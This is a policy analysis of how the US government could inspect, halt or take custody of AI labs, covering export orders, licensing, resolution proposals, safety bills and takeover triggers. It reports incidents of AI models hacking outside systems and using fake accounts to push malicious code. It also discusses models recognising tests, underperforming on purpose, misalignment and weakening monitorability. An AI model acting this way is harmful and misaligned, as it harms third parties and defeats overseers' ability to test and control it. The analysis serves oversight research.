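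Commerce issued the order, and the danger may have been real. Even the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that strongly criticises the administration's AI policy, accepts that another administration might have done something similar. Some people still saw the order as part of the Pentagon's feud with the company. Hegseth encouraged this by posting that weekend that every passing day proved he had been right to throw the company out.

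The episode is the best evidence so far that the government can deal with an unsafe lab without taking it over. Officials got a dangerous service offline in an afternoon, which is faster than the FDIC closes a bank. But they did it by cutting off users, and the weights stayed on servers Anthropic controlled. An order barring access by foreign nationals could also keep a lab's own foreign researchers away from the model, including people who might know how to fix it. The rules generally don't apply to software its developer has already published, so they would do little about a model whose weights anyone can download.

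### Reviewing models before release

On 2 June, ten days before the export order, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models. One clause rules out using it to create a mandatory licence for releasing a model. On 26 June OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI told the government who those partners were. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

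Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to a licensing system. The government had just forced a competitor's models offline when OpenAI agreed, so its agreement was hardly voluntary. No statute says which models need approval, what standard they must meet or how a company can appeal. Conner worries that a president could give one political party early access to a powerful model, or hold back a company while its rival launches. The administration finished a detailed framework in August, but Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished.

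Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House and was about to join OpenAI, objected on more practical grounds in Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*. He wrote that in June nobody knew what a lab had to do to get approval, including the officials who gave it, and that few of those officials had any experience with frontier AI. The government's testing centre had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. Ball added that delay is expensive because a model earns the most in its first months.

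The administration can answer that the programme is voluntary by its own terms, that OpenAI cooperated and that the delay lasted 12 days. It also has a strong argument about the danger, since Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos before letting outsiders use it and first offered it for defensive security work, and Ball agrees that the security concerns are legitimate. Without a federal licensing law, an informal request was probably the quickest way to delay a model that might help hackers. None of this explains why the framework has to stay secret. Officials could publish the standard, the deadline for a decision and the name of whoever makes it, while withholding the details of particular weaknesses.

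Release may also be the wrong time to check a model. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told Axios that tests before a launch will always be under pressure to finish quickly. Thieves can steal an unreleased model, and staff can misuse it, so Toner would have someone assess the strongest models inside each company every quarter. That would be closer to bank supervision, and a future receiver would know much more about what it was taking over.

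### Owning part of a lab

Some politicians want the government to own shares in AI companies, as it already does in other industries. In August 2025 the administration took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, largely in exchange for subsidies the company was due to receive, and agreed to hold the shares passively, without a board seat.

A similar stake in a lab would earn the government money if the lab did well, but it wouldn't give the government custody. Shareholders can vote and collect dividends, but they can't enter the building and change the passwords to the weights. At Anthropic, where the founders' company controls most votes, they couldn't count on winning a vote either. A receiver, by contrast, has full control of the assets without owning them.

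A "golden share" would come closer to control. The government got one in US Steel in 2025 as a condition of letting a Japanese company buy the firm, and it gives the President a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad. A golden share in a lab could work much like the Dutch minister's veto at Nexperia. But a veto can only stop managers from doing something, so it is little use when the lab needs someone to repair its security.

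Owning ordinary shares also gives the government a conflict of interest. Suppose it owned 10% of a lab worth $1 trillion, and switching off a dangerous model would cut the lab's value by a fifth. The decision would cost the Treasury $20 billion. Officials might still switch it off, but they would have a reason to wait for better evidence and to be harder on the lab's competitors.

### What officials still couldn't do

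The government could offer money to an insolvent lab. The Defense Production Act allows loans and purchase commitments to build up industries that matter for defense, within the funding Congress has provided. Officials could also use export controls to stop a foreign buyer from getting the weights. But they couldn't appoint anyone to keep the lab running while they looked for a safe American buyer. The lab's operation and sale would be up to its managers and a bankruptcy judge.

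Officials can cut off an unsafe lab's customers within hours and discourage its next release. This does almost nothing to stop thieves from copying the weights, which remain behind the same poor security. Officials can press the managers to improve security and threaten them with the loss of federal contracts, but they can't put in their own engineers. The pressure also works best on a company that cares about its revenue. Anthropic estimated that the Pentagon's measures would cost it billions of dollars in 2026 and still refused to drop its two restrictions.

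The government would find it even harder to deal with a lab that insiders had captured. Banning the lab's products would mostly hurt its shareholders and customers, and the insiders could keep using the weights privately. The legitimate board could sue to regain control of the company, and prosecutors could charge people who had broken the law. But no agency is responsible for securing the weights in the meantime or for installing managers the board would accept.

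Officials can therefore already stop a lab on very little public evidence, but their existing powers leave a gap when it comes to taking custody of a lab and managing it. A resolution law that left those powers unchanged would give the government a better way to look after a lab, but would not make it more careful about when to shut one down.

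## Who has proposed a resolution power for AI companies?

Two groups have proposed ways to deal with a troubled AI lab, and they mostly worry about different things. Economic-policy writers expect an AI company to run out of money, and want the public to get something useful from what is left of it. They are the only group to have proposed anything like receivership. Members of Congress who write AI safety bills expect a model to hurt people, and want officials to be able to stop it.

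### A copy of bank law for AI companies

*The Won't Get Fooled Again Act* is the proposal that copies bank law most closely. It is a policy paper, not a bill, from the progressive think tank New Consensus. It covers failing banks as well as failing AI companies because it starts from the risk that an AI bubble could burst and damage the banks that lend to the industry, often through private credit funds.

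New Consensus opposes both bailouts and ordinary bankruptcy for a failed lab. In a bankruptcy sale, a foreign rival could buy the weights for far less than they cost to make, and advertisers could buy the users' personal data. A domestic buyer would probably be one of the surviving tech giants. If the lab closed, hospitals and banks that relied on its models would suddenly lose them.

Long before any failure, a new Technology Stability Oversight Council would designate some companies as "systemically important technology institutions". The heads of the Treasury, the new receiver, and the competition, communications and cybersecurity agencies would sit on the council. They would consider whether essential services depend on the company, whether its customers could switch to another supplier, how closely it is connected to the financial system, and how big it is. Regulators designate financial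 companies under Dodd-Frank in a similar way, but the proposal drops the requirement that a company be mainly financial, a requirement that keeps labs out of Title II.

New Consensus gives numerical size thresholds for banks, such as $250 billion of assets, but leaves the thresholds for AI companies open. None of its criteria concerns danger. A lab with few customers might therefore escape designation even if its model could help someone build a weapon, and a cloud company with harmless software might be designated.

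Designated companies would have to prepare for conversion into public bodies by keeping detailed technical documentation, writing plans to keep critical services running, and putting their code in escrow, where a third party holds a copy and releases it if the company fails. This is one of the best parts of the proposal, because any receiver would need these things, whatever happened to the company afterwards.

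New Consensus proposes a receiver called the Federal Digital Infrastructure Corporation, or "FDIC-Tech", which could be a new agency or a division of the existing FDIC. It would have a version of the orderly liquidation authority and could seize a failing company, remove its managers and run the business as a "bridge entity". It would put continuity of service ahead of what creditors recover. Like the FDIC, it would have to minimize the cost to taxpayers. But New Consensus wants it to turn a failed lab into a public body, so it wouldn't have to sell the weights to the highest bidder.

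FDIC-Tech could also issue "preservation orders", which would forbid a failing company from deleting code, data or weights, even if its contracts or internal policies required deletion on insolvency. New Consensus would also let the government keep models built on illegally gathered data and try to clean them up. The Federal Trade Commission has sometimes made companies delete such models.

Preservation orders make sense for an insolvent lab, because managers might otherwise destroy evidence or the only asset that could repay creditors. The orders are riskier if the weights are dangerous. Suppose a lab's security team found thieves inside its network and had an hour to delete a model before they reached it. Under a preservation order, the engineers would have to either break the law or let the thieves take the weights. The order would need an exception for emergencies, and FDIC-Tech would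 need staff on call at night.

### Where it mixes up two kinds of control

In one part of the proposal, FDIC-Tech acts as receiver for an insolvent company. In another, a company that is failing "or likely to fail" goes into a federal conservatorship modelled on those of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. In both cases, FDIC-Tech then takes on the company's senior debts, gets all the shares and cancels the old ones, and the company becomes a non-profit.

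Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's shareholders kept their shares under conservatorship. A conservator is supposed to preserve a company, not cancel its shares and permanently change its purpose. Since the government would own the whole company, at least at first, the result is nationalisation through two other procedures.

The confusion matters for shareholders. New Consensus defends wiping out a failed bank's shareholders because their shares are already worthless. That argument also holds for an insolvent lab, but it is much weaker for a lab that is only likely to fail, whose shares might still be worth billions of dollars. It is weaker still because a separate valuation rule would ignore the lab's expected future revenue. A clearer law would put a company that might recover into conservatorship, let shareholders keep their shares, and move to receivership only if the rescue failed.

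A converted frontier lab would be a research institute modelled on CERN, the European particle physics organisation. Its board would represent scientists, civil society, the government and the staff. It would study AI safety, build "public option" models, and give researchers at universities and non-profits access to the weights under strict safety protocols. Failed data-centre companies would become a national research cloud that charged businesses commercial rates and gave researchers a discount.

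Opening the weights to outside researchers conflicts somewhat with keeping them secure. Access through the institute's own servers would be fairly safe, but each researcher who received a copy could lose it. New Consensus doesn't choose between these two kinds of access.

### Who pays

New Consensus wants the AI industry to pay for its scheme. High-end chips and large training runs would be taxed, and designated companies would pay premiums into a Digital Stability Fund, much as banks pay for deposit insurance. Companies with the most debt, the most dangerous models or the worst safety records would pay the highest premiums. Danger affects nothing else in the scheme, so an unsafe lab that could afford the premium would carry on as before.

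The paper doesn't estimate how much the AI fund would raise, but it estimates that a surcharge on the largest banks, for the banking half of the plan, would bring in $15–20 billion a year. Anthropic's compute deals with SpaceX could cost around $100 million a day, so an AI fund of $15 billion could pay for about 150 days of that compute and would have nothing left for other expenses. Customers' payments would cover some of the bill, though probably less if customers were leaving.

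Deposit insurance also works partly because thousands of banks contribute and they rarely all fail together. There are only a few frontier labs, and the same crash could hit all of them. If the crash came in the next year or two, the fund would be nearly empty and the companies meant to fill it would be short of cash.

Taking on the senior debt makes this worse. In the FDIC's plan for a megabank, the parent's bondholders absorb the losses, but under New Consensus's plan, a lab's senior lenders would apparently keep their full claim, now against the government. This is strange for a proposal meant mainly to end bailouts.

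As extra protection, New Consensus would have the President use the Defense Production Act to "allocate" a failing company's compute and intellectual property to FDIC-Tech. That would stretch the Act's little-used allocation power. A more modest suggestion is for the committee that vets foreign investment to automatically review any sale of a designated company's assets in bankruptcy. Congress could adopt that on its own, and it would probably be worth having, though it wouldn't stop a sale to an American company with terrible security.

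### Public labs and public clouds

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, want a similar outcome through a much simpler process. They argue that if investors decide OpenAI and Anthropic can't make money, the government should "catch the companies as they fall" and turn them into public agencies. The research and product teams would become something like a national laboratory, overseen by Congress. The data centres would become regulated utilities with local or regional owners, like water or electricity. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs, though Schneier and Sanders don't claim that any began as a failed private company.

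Their essay explains why the government might want a failed lab but not how it would get one. It has no procedure for deciding that a lab has failed or for paying its creditors, and it assigns nobody to hold the model weights between the collapse and the opening of the new agency. A resolution law has to cover all three, although a newspaper essay can reasonably leave them out.

Cost would also be a problem. Schneier and Sanders mention that Congress manages a research budget of about $200 billion. Anthropic's SpaceX deals alone could cost some $36 billion a year, nearly a fifth of that. Schneier and Sanders would save money by ending the race between labs to train ever larger models. But frontier models become outdated quickly, so a public lab that trained less would soon fall behind the frontier, though it might still provide a good public service.

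They also argue that the leading models are "basically commodities" that perform much alike, which weakens the case for rescuing any particular lab. If so, customers of a failed lab could move to a rival, and New Consensus's council would struggle to show that the lab had no substitute. The worry about who gets the weights would remain, but the government could deal with that by controlling the sale. The markets also haven't rejected Anthropic, which has gone public since the essay appeared.

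In *After the AI Crash*, Ramzanali (2026) argues for letting the labs fail. He opposes bailouts of AI companies, other technology companies and the financial firms that backed them. If the government does help a company, he thinks the public should get something in return, such as shares. Ramzanali, who directs AI policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university research group, argues that Congress should prepare for a crash now because reforms that take time to write get shelved in an emergency.

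Ramzanali would instead turn "stranded" data centres, which no longer have a paying use, into a public cloud, and keep funding AI research that companies abandon. The supply could be large, since more than 3,000 data centres are planned or under construction in the United States. This would give the state custody of compute but not of weights or a lab, so it would not settle what happens to the models. It is by far the easiest of these plans to carry out, because nobody can copy a data centre and take it abroad.

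He also proposes separating the companies that develop models from those that own data centres, a "Glass-Steagall for AI", after the 1933 law that separated ordinary banking from investment banking. This could matter a great deal for resolution, because OpenAI and Anthropic are separate companies that a receiver could take over, but Google's AI lab is not. A receiver for Google would have to take over its search engine and YouTube as well, and the lab is unlikely to become insolvent while it is part of Google. Splitting these businesses beforehand would give a receiver a smaller company to take over, but the separated lab could run out of money without a rich parent.

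### The case against a special regime

Critics of bailouts doubt that AI companies need special treatment. In the Open Markets Institute's *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, Matthew Scherer argues that the AI industry is neither strategically important nor vital to the economy. He also argues that tech companies aren't like banks, so the collapse of one wouldn't spread through the financial system the way a bank's would. In his view, other policies could deal with the damage better than bailouts, which encourage companies to take the same risks again and undermine trust in democracy.

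Scherer's worry has some basis, since OpenAI's finance chief suggested a federal "backstop" for AI infrastructure in November 2025, then withdrew the suggestion after a public outcry. Scherer also warns about hidden bailouts, in which the government excuses a company from taxes or other legal obligations.

He is right that labs don't face bank runs, but his own figures show that a crash would still hurt. About 60% of Americans own shares, and the US stock market is worth more than twice what the country produces in a year. Putting one lab into receivership wouldn't stop the market from falling, though, so those figures are a better argument for helping households than for rescuing a lab.

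The claim that AI has no strategic importance is harder to accept after a year in which the Pentagon threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it. Still, a technology can be important without every company that makes it being essential. People arguing for designation can easily miss this distinction because officials can only designate companies, not a technology.

Scherer's argument is also about bailouts rather than receivership, which removes the owners and managers that a bailout protects. It applies more directly to New Consensus's proposal to take on senior debt, because doing so would rescue the lenders.

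The free-market alternative is to let failing labs go through ordinary bankruptcy. According to figures Ramzanali cites, 4,800 of the 7,000 to 10,000 internet companies launched in the dot-com years no longer existed by mid-2003, and the country managed without a special regime for them. Designation could even make a crash more likely, because lenders might assume that the government would never let a designated lab disappear and charge it too little interest. Private labs would also have to pay premiums that could one day fund a public competitor.

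These are good reasons not to set up a large new agency just to protect the economy. But they don't cover a lab's model weights, which could help someone carry out a cyberattack, unlike anything a failed online shop had to sell in 2001. A critic could accept bankruptcy for everything else and still want a public official to approve the buyer of the weights.

### Bills aimed at dangerous models

The safety bills in Congress focus on the dangers of AI and contain little about money. A government could inspect a lab, block the release of a model, pause a model's development or use, hold the weights, or run the company. The main bills, none of which is law, provide for some mixture of the first three.

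Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped with a weapon in ways that aren't publicly available, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. Property doesn't include the value of shares, so investors' losses on shares don't count toward the $1 billion.

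The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private auditor with access to unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding.

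These rules look like a response to the kind of order Anthropic received in June. The Secretary would have to state the reasons for an order and the conditions for lifting it, and would bear the burden of justifying it at a quick hearing. The company could then go to court. The bill would also make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still try to avoid these rules by citing a different reason, such as export control. If Congress later created a receiver for AI labs, it would need to add an exception so that the receiver could switch off a dangerous model.

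The July bill leaves a gap in protecting model weights. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes risk from how a developer *stores* a model, so poor security could count. But the summary's list of what the Secretary may suspend or restrict doesn't include storage, and suspending a model's use doesn't stop a thief from copying it. The Secretary could perhaps make better security a condition of lifting the order. That would give the managers a strong reason to fix the problem, but nobody else would take over if they couldn't.

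The bill also requires developers to report any unauthorised access to the weights. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, counts this among three kinds of incident that developers must report even without proof of harm. The duty might help outsiders learn that insiders had captured a lab, but those insiders would be running the company that has to make the report.

By December, Trahan had a revised version, without Obernolte as a formal co-sponsor. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares it with two newer proposals and finds it the least prescriptive, because it sets no binding federal safety standards. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

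Senator Adam Schiff, who had earlier argued against bailing out AI companies, announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. The Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Licensing releases would do little, however, about a model stolen before release.

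The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November, and Jacobs promised "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Officials could limit how fast a lab's models gain capabilities. They could also require a certain amount of human oversight, which might rule out fully automated AI research.

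On-site evaluators would be the closest equivalent to bank examiners in any of these bills. They might notice that a lab had been captured before any other outsider did, and they could tell a future receiver where the weights were, but they couldn't remove the managers. Most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the emergency power to halt a model would begin almost immediately.

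Other proposals are narrower. A bipartisan bill from Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). It would let the government block a model only if the model posed an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from control. After June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a high threshold, but this one may still be right, and it is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act.

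Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar go much further in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which they introduced in September. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected in November that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A lab that stops work under a ban still has its model weights, and may soon be unable to pay the people guarding them.

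Some of the Senate texts mention nationalisation. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a federal testing programme and have the Energy Secretary develop a permanent framework from the results, according to *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market*. The bill includes nationalisation among the options that officials could propose if superintelligence seemed likely. A draft from Senator Marsha Blackburn also mentions it. Congress would have to pass another law before officials could use that option. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill.

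### Which labs the proposals would reach

Passing one proposal from each group wouldn't cover all three test cases. If New Consensus's plan and the SAFE AI Act both passed, an insolvent lab could get a receiver, and an unsafe lab could get inspectors and an order to stop. But a solvent lab that couldn't protect its weights would keep the weights and its managers. In a captured lab, officials could order the insiders to stop using a dangerous model, but nobody would be responsible for removing them and returning control to the proper board.

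| Proposal | What the state could do | Insolvent lab | Unsafe lab | Captured lab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Consensus | Hold and run | Yes, if designated | No | No |
| Schneier and Sanders | Hold and run | Yes, but with no procedure | No | No |
| Ramzanali | Hold and run stranded data centres | Compute only | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Inspect through auditors, block, pause | No | Can stop the model, but not secure the weights | Only if the model is dangerous |
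| MONITOR Act | Inspect through auditors, block | No | Can stop a release | No |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Inspect directly, block, pause | No | Can stop the model and limit further development | Only if the model is dangerous |
| Lieu's bill | Shut down a model in an emergency | No | Can stop the model | Only in an emergency the bill covers |
| Anthropic's draft | Inspect through evaluators, block | No | Can stop the model above a high threshold | Only if the model is dangerous |
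| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban, pause | No | Can stop development | No |
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Inspect; nationalisation only as an option to propose | No | Testing | No |

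## What should trigger a takeover?

No single number could trigger the takeover of an AI lab as the capital ratio can for a bank, because insolvency, poor safety and capture are different kinds of failure. There are at least seven possible triggers.

| Possible trigger | Who would notice first | How soon | How a lab could game or dispute it | Test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insolvency | Lenders, suppliers, auditors | Often months ahead | Borrow from suppliers who are also investors | Insolvent |
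| Capability threshold | The lab, then outside testers | Before release, if they test in time | Move the threshold or attack the test | Unsafe |
| Serious incident | Victims, testers or the lab | Hours to many months | Blame the user or the test set-up | Unsafe |
| Theft of weights | Security staff or intelligence agencies | Perhaps never | Avoid looking too hard | Unsafe, or captured if insiders are the thieves |
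| Defiance of an order | The regulator | The day the deadline passes | Comply on paper, or challenge the order | Unsafe or captured |
| Concealment from examiners | The examiners | As soon as they ask | Plead trade secrets | Any of the three |
| Breach of governance | Directors, trustees, staff | Hours for a lock-out, longer for anything subtler | Argue about who the proper board is | Captured |

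### Money, orders and records

For a lab, cash would make a better trigger than equity. Equity depends on what the weights are worth, and nobody knows that until someone bids for them. A lab with $12 billion in the bank and a shortfall of $2 billion a month will run out of cash in six months, and a law could require it to open its books to a receiver at that point. But a lab that is nearly out of cash can become well funded in a day if investors like its next model. Publishing how many months of cash a lab has left could also scare off the investors who would have saved it, so regulators should probably keep that number confidential, as they do with bank examiners' ratings.

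Defiance of an order is easy to prove if the order was specific. It is easy to check whether a lab has removed 40 people's access to the weights by Friday, but a lab could dispute whether it had obeyed an order to "make the model safe". This trigger works only if someone has already spotted the danger and had the legal power to give the order. The order might also be a bad one, especially if officials want to punish a critic, as one court found they did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Bank law deals with this by requiring a *final* order, which the bank has had a chance to contest, and a law for labs should do the same.

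Concealment is the most promising trigger, because using it doesn't require agreement about how dangerous a model is. Labs already give some outsiders access, and in September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, continuing access like an employee's. He cited the supervisors who work inside some banks as a precedent. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replies that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. This is the crucial difference from bank examiners, whose authority a bank can't revoke. A lab that sent its evaluators home today would mostly lose goodwill.

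A law would have to define concealment narrowly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR had seen that evidence, so Anthropic withheld it only from the public. Concealment should mean withholding information from the agency that examines the lab, so that labs remain free to keep secrets from competitors.

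A lab that fails to report an incident it doesn't know about isn't concealing it either. In July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of security tests, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' computer systems. The search had missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while assembling transcripts for METR, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A wider scan of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. If an examiner had asked about such incidents in July, Anthropic's staff would have unknowingly given a wrong answer.

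### Capabilities, incidents and stolen weights

A capability threshold is a level of skill, for example at hacking or designing biological weapons, that a lab or a law specifies in advance. Crossing it could alert regulators before anything has gone wrong. But testers often can't find the limits of a model's abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release and couldn't put an upper limit on what the model could do. A commentary titled *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that models now do too well on Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research for the scores to be informative. Models can also underperform on purpose when testers tell them to, although CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that British government researchers had not yet seen them do it spontaneously.

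Labs also set their own thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists changes to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If evaluators with unusually good access can't be sure whether a lab has crossed a threshold, a judge is unlikely to be able to tell.

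Crossing a capability threshold doesn't mean a lab is badly run. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model, which had crossed the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The newsletter *AI #181* noted that Astra was still on track for a wide release, and the model came out in November. With an automatic trigger, the government would have taken over a company that had noticed a danger and slowed down. Every frontier lab, including the careful ones, will probably cross such a threshold eventually. It would make more sense to use capability as Dodd-Frank uses size, to decide which companies get closer supervision.

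Serious incidents are harder to ignore, but it can be unclear who is at fault. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with live internet access. In nine of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

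That is alarming behaviour, but the institute had deliberately left the internet connected, and the safeguards that protect Anthropic's public models were off. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) re-created the exercise and found similar problems in other companies' models, though Mythos 5's were particularly prominent. The same summer, an OpenAI agent under test hacked Hugging Face, another AI company, and X-Risk Daily reported that OpenAI slowed its development work as a result. A regulator who took over a lab after one such incident might be choosing that lab only because its model happened to be under test. Waiting for an incident that kills 50 people would defeat the purpose, even though it would settle most arguments about seriousness. Smaller incidents are a good reason to send in inspectors the same day.

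Theft of a model's weights is a poor trigger because the receiver would take over only after the weights had been copied. It would also let a foreign intelligence service force the takeover of an American lab by stealing from it. Regulators could instead test whether theft is possible by hiring professional hackers to try to steal the weights. The result would be clear, and a lab that failed could fix the weakness and ask for another test. A lab could complain that the attackers had unrealistic resources, but that is a much smaller dispute than one about a model's intentions. For a lab with a dangerous model, repeated failure in these tests may be the closest equivalent to a bank's falling capital ratio.

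Several of these triggers rely on labs to report on themselves. Anthropic's August report disclosed a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, which Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses. If such a disclosure could trigger a takeover, the lab's lawyers would remove it. The law should therefore count prompt reporting in a lab's favour and concealment of the same facts against it.

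### Which board is the proper one?

Insiders who lock the board out of the building are easy to spot. Most disputes would be less clear, as OpenAI's was in November 2023. Its board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday, and within days nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The board agreed to take him back the following week, and most of the directors who had removed him left. One could describe this as insiders overpowering the board, or as the board correcting a mistake. Since the directors agreed to the outcome, it wasn't capture in the sense used here.

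A federal agency with the power to act on its own would have had to choose a side that weekend, with very little information and a strong temptation to favor the side it liked. A safer trigger would require a petition from directors or trustees, then a quick court decision on who holds the board's powers. The Dutch Enterprise Chamber did something similar for Nexperia's directors in about a day. No director would petition if the whole board had joined the insiders, so shareholders, or trustees such as Anthropic's, should also be able to.

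### How well can anyone measure the danger?

The hardest case is a lab whose model might be dangerous because it is misaligned, meaning it pursues aims its developers didn't intend. In its August report, Anthropic judged that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe.

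The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but made no redactions.

METR (2026) had reached a similarly mixed judgment in May. It agreed that the risk from automated research at Anthropic was very low, but found the company's evidence inadequate and relied on other evidence. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no".

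Whether a trigger is met therefore depends a lot on who has to prove what. METR's reviews suggest that Anthropic might have failed in 2026 if it had to show that its models were safe, but it would have passed easily if the regulator had to show that they were dangerous. Requiring labs to prove safety would put nearly every frontier lab at risk of a takeover, while requiring the regulator to prove danger would miss a danger that nobody yet knows how to detect. It seems reasonable to make the lab prove safety before it may release a model, and to make the government prove danger before it may take the company.

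Tests are also becoming less reliable because models suspect they are being tested. A pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), found that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected.

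A regulator needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes, if at all, when it detects that it may be in a test, and the evidence on that is thin. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company gave little or no estimate of the direction or size of this effect. Anthropic and the UK institute also disagree about why newer models did better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise. The improvement would be good news if it came from better training, but if it came from better recognition of tests, the results would be a poor guide to behaviour in real use.

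In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies' claims are too vague to verify. She wants evaluators to produce and publish far more evidence before anyone talks about auditing.

### What false alarms would do

Even a good test can produce mostly false alarms if real danger is rare. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose that 2% of safety reviews concern a truly dangerous lab. The test catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 reviews:

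| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous lab | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Safe lab | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 67 | 933 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or about 27%, are right. If regulators reviewed five labs every quarter and took over each one that failed, they would seize a safe lab about once a year and a dangerous one about once every three years. Test awareness could make this worse. If it cut the share of dangerous labs that the test catches from 90% to 50%, only 17% of alarms would be right.

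Acting on a 27% chance can be justified. With 49 false alarms for every 18 real ones, the benefit of stopping a dangerous lab must be at least 2.7 times the harm of acting against a safe one. If thousands of lives are at stake, even a takeover might meet that standard. But the government also has milder options. If switching off a model for two weeks would prevent most of the harm, a takeover's added benefit is limited to preventing the rest, and it is far more disruptive. A safe lab can switch its model back on after two weeks, but it may never get back the engineers who left because of a mistaken takeover. If the problem is security, the milder option would be to temporarily limit who can access the weights.

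A pause also leaves time for a second test. If that test were equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, about 16 of the 18 dangerous labs would fail again, but only two or three of the 49 safe ones. About 87% of the labs that failed both tests would then be dangerous. But the errors could easily be related, because a model that recognised the first test might well recognise the second. The second check should therefore be of a different kind, such as a search of the model's real work inside the company.

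### Pacific Gas and Electric's six steps

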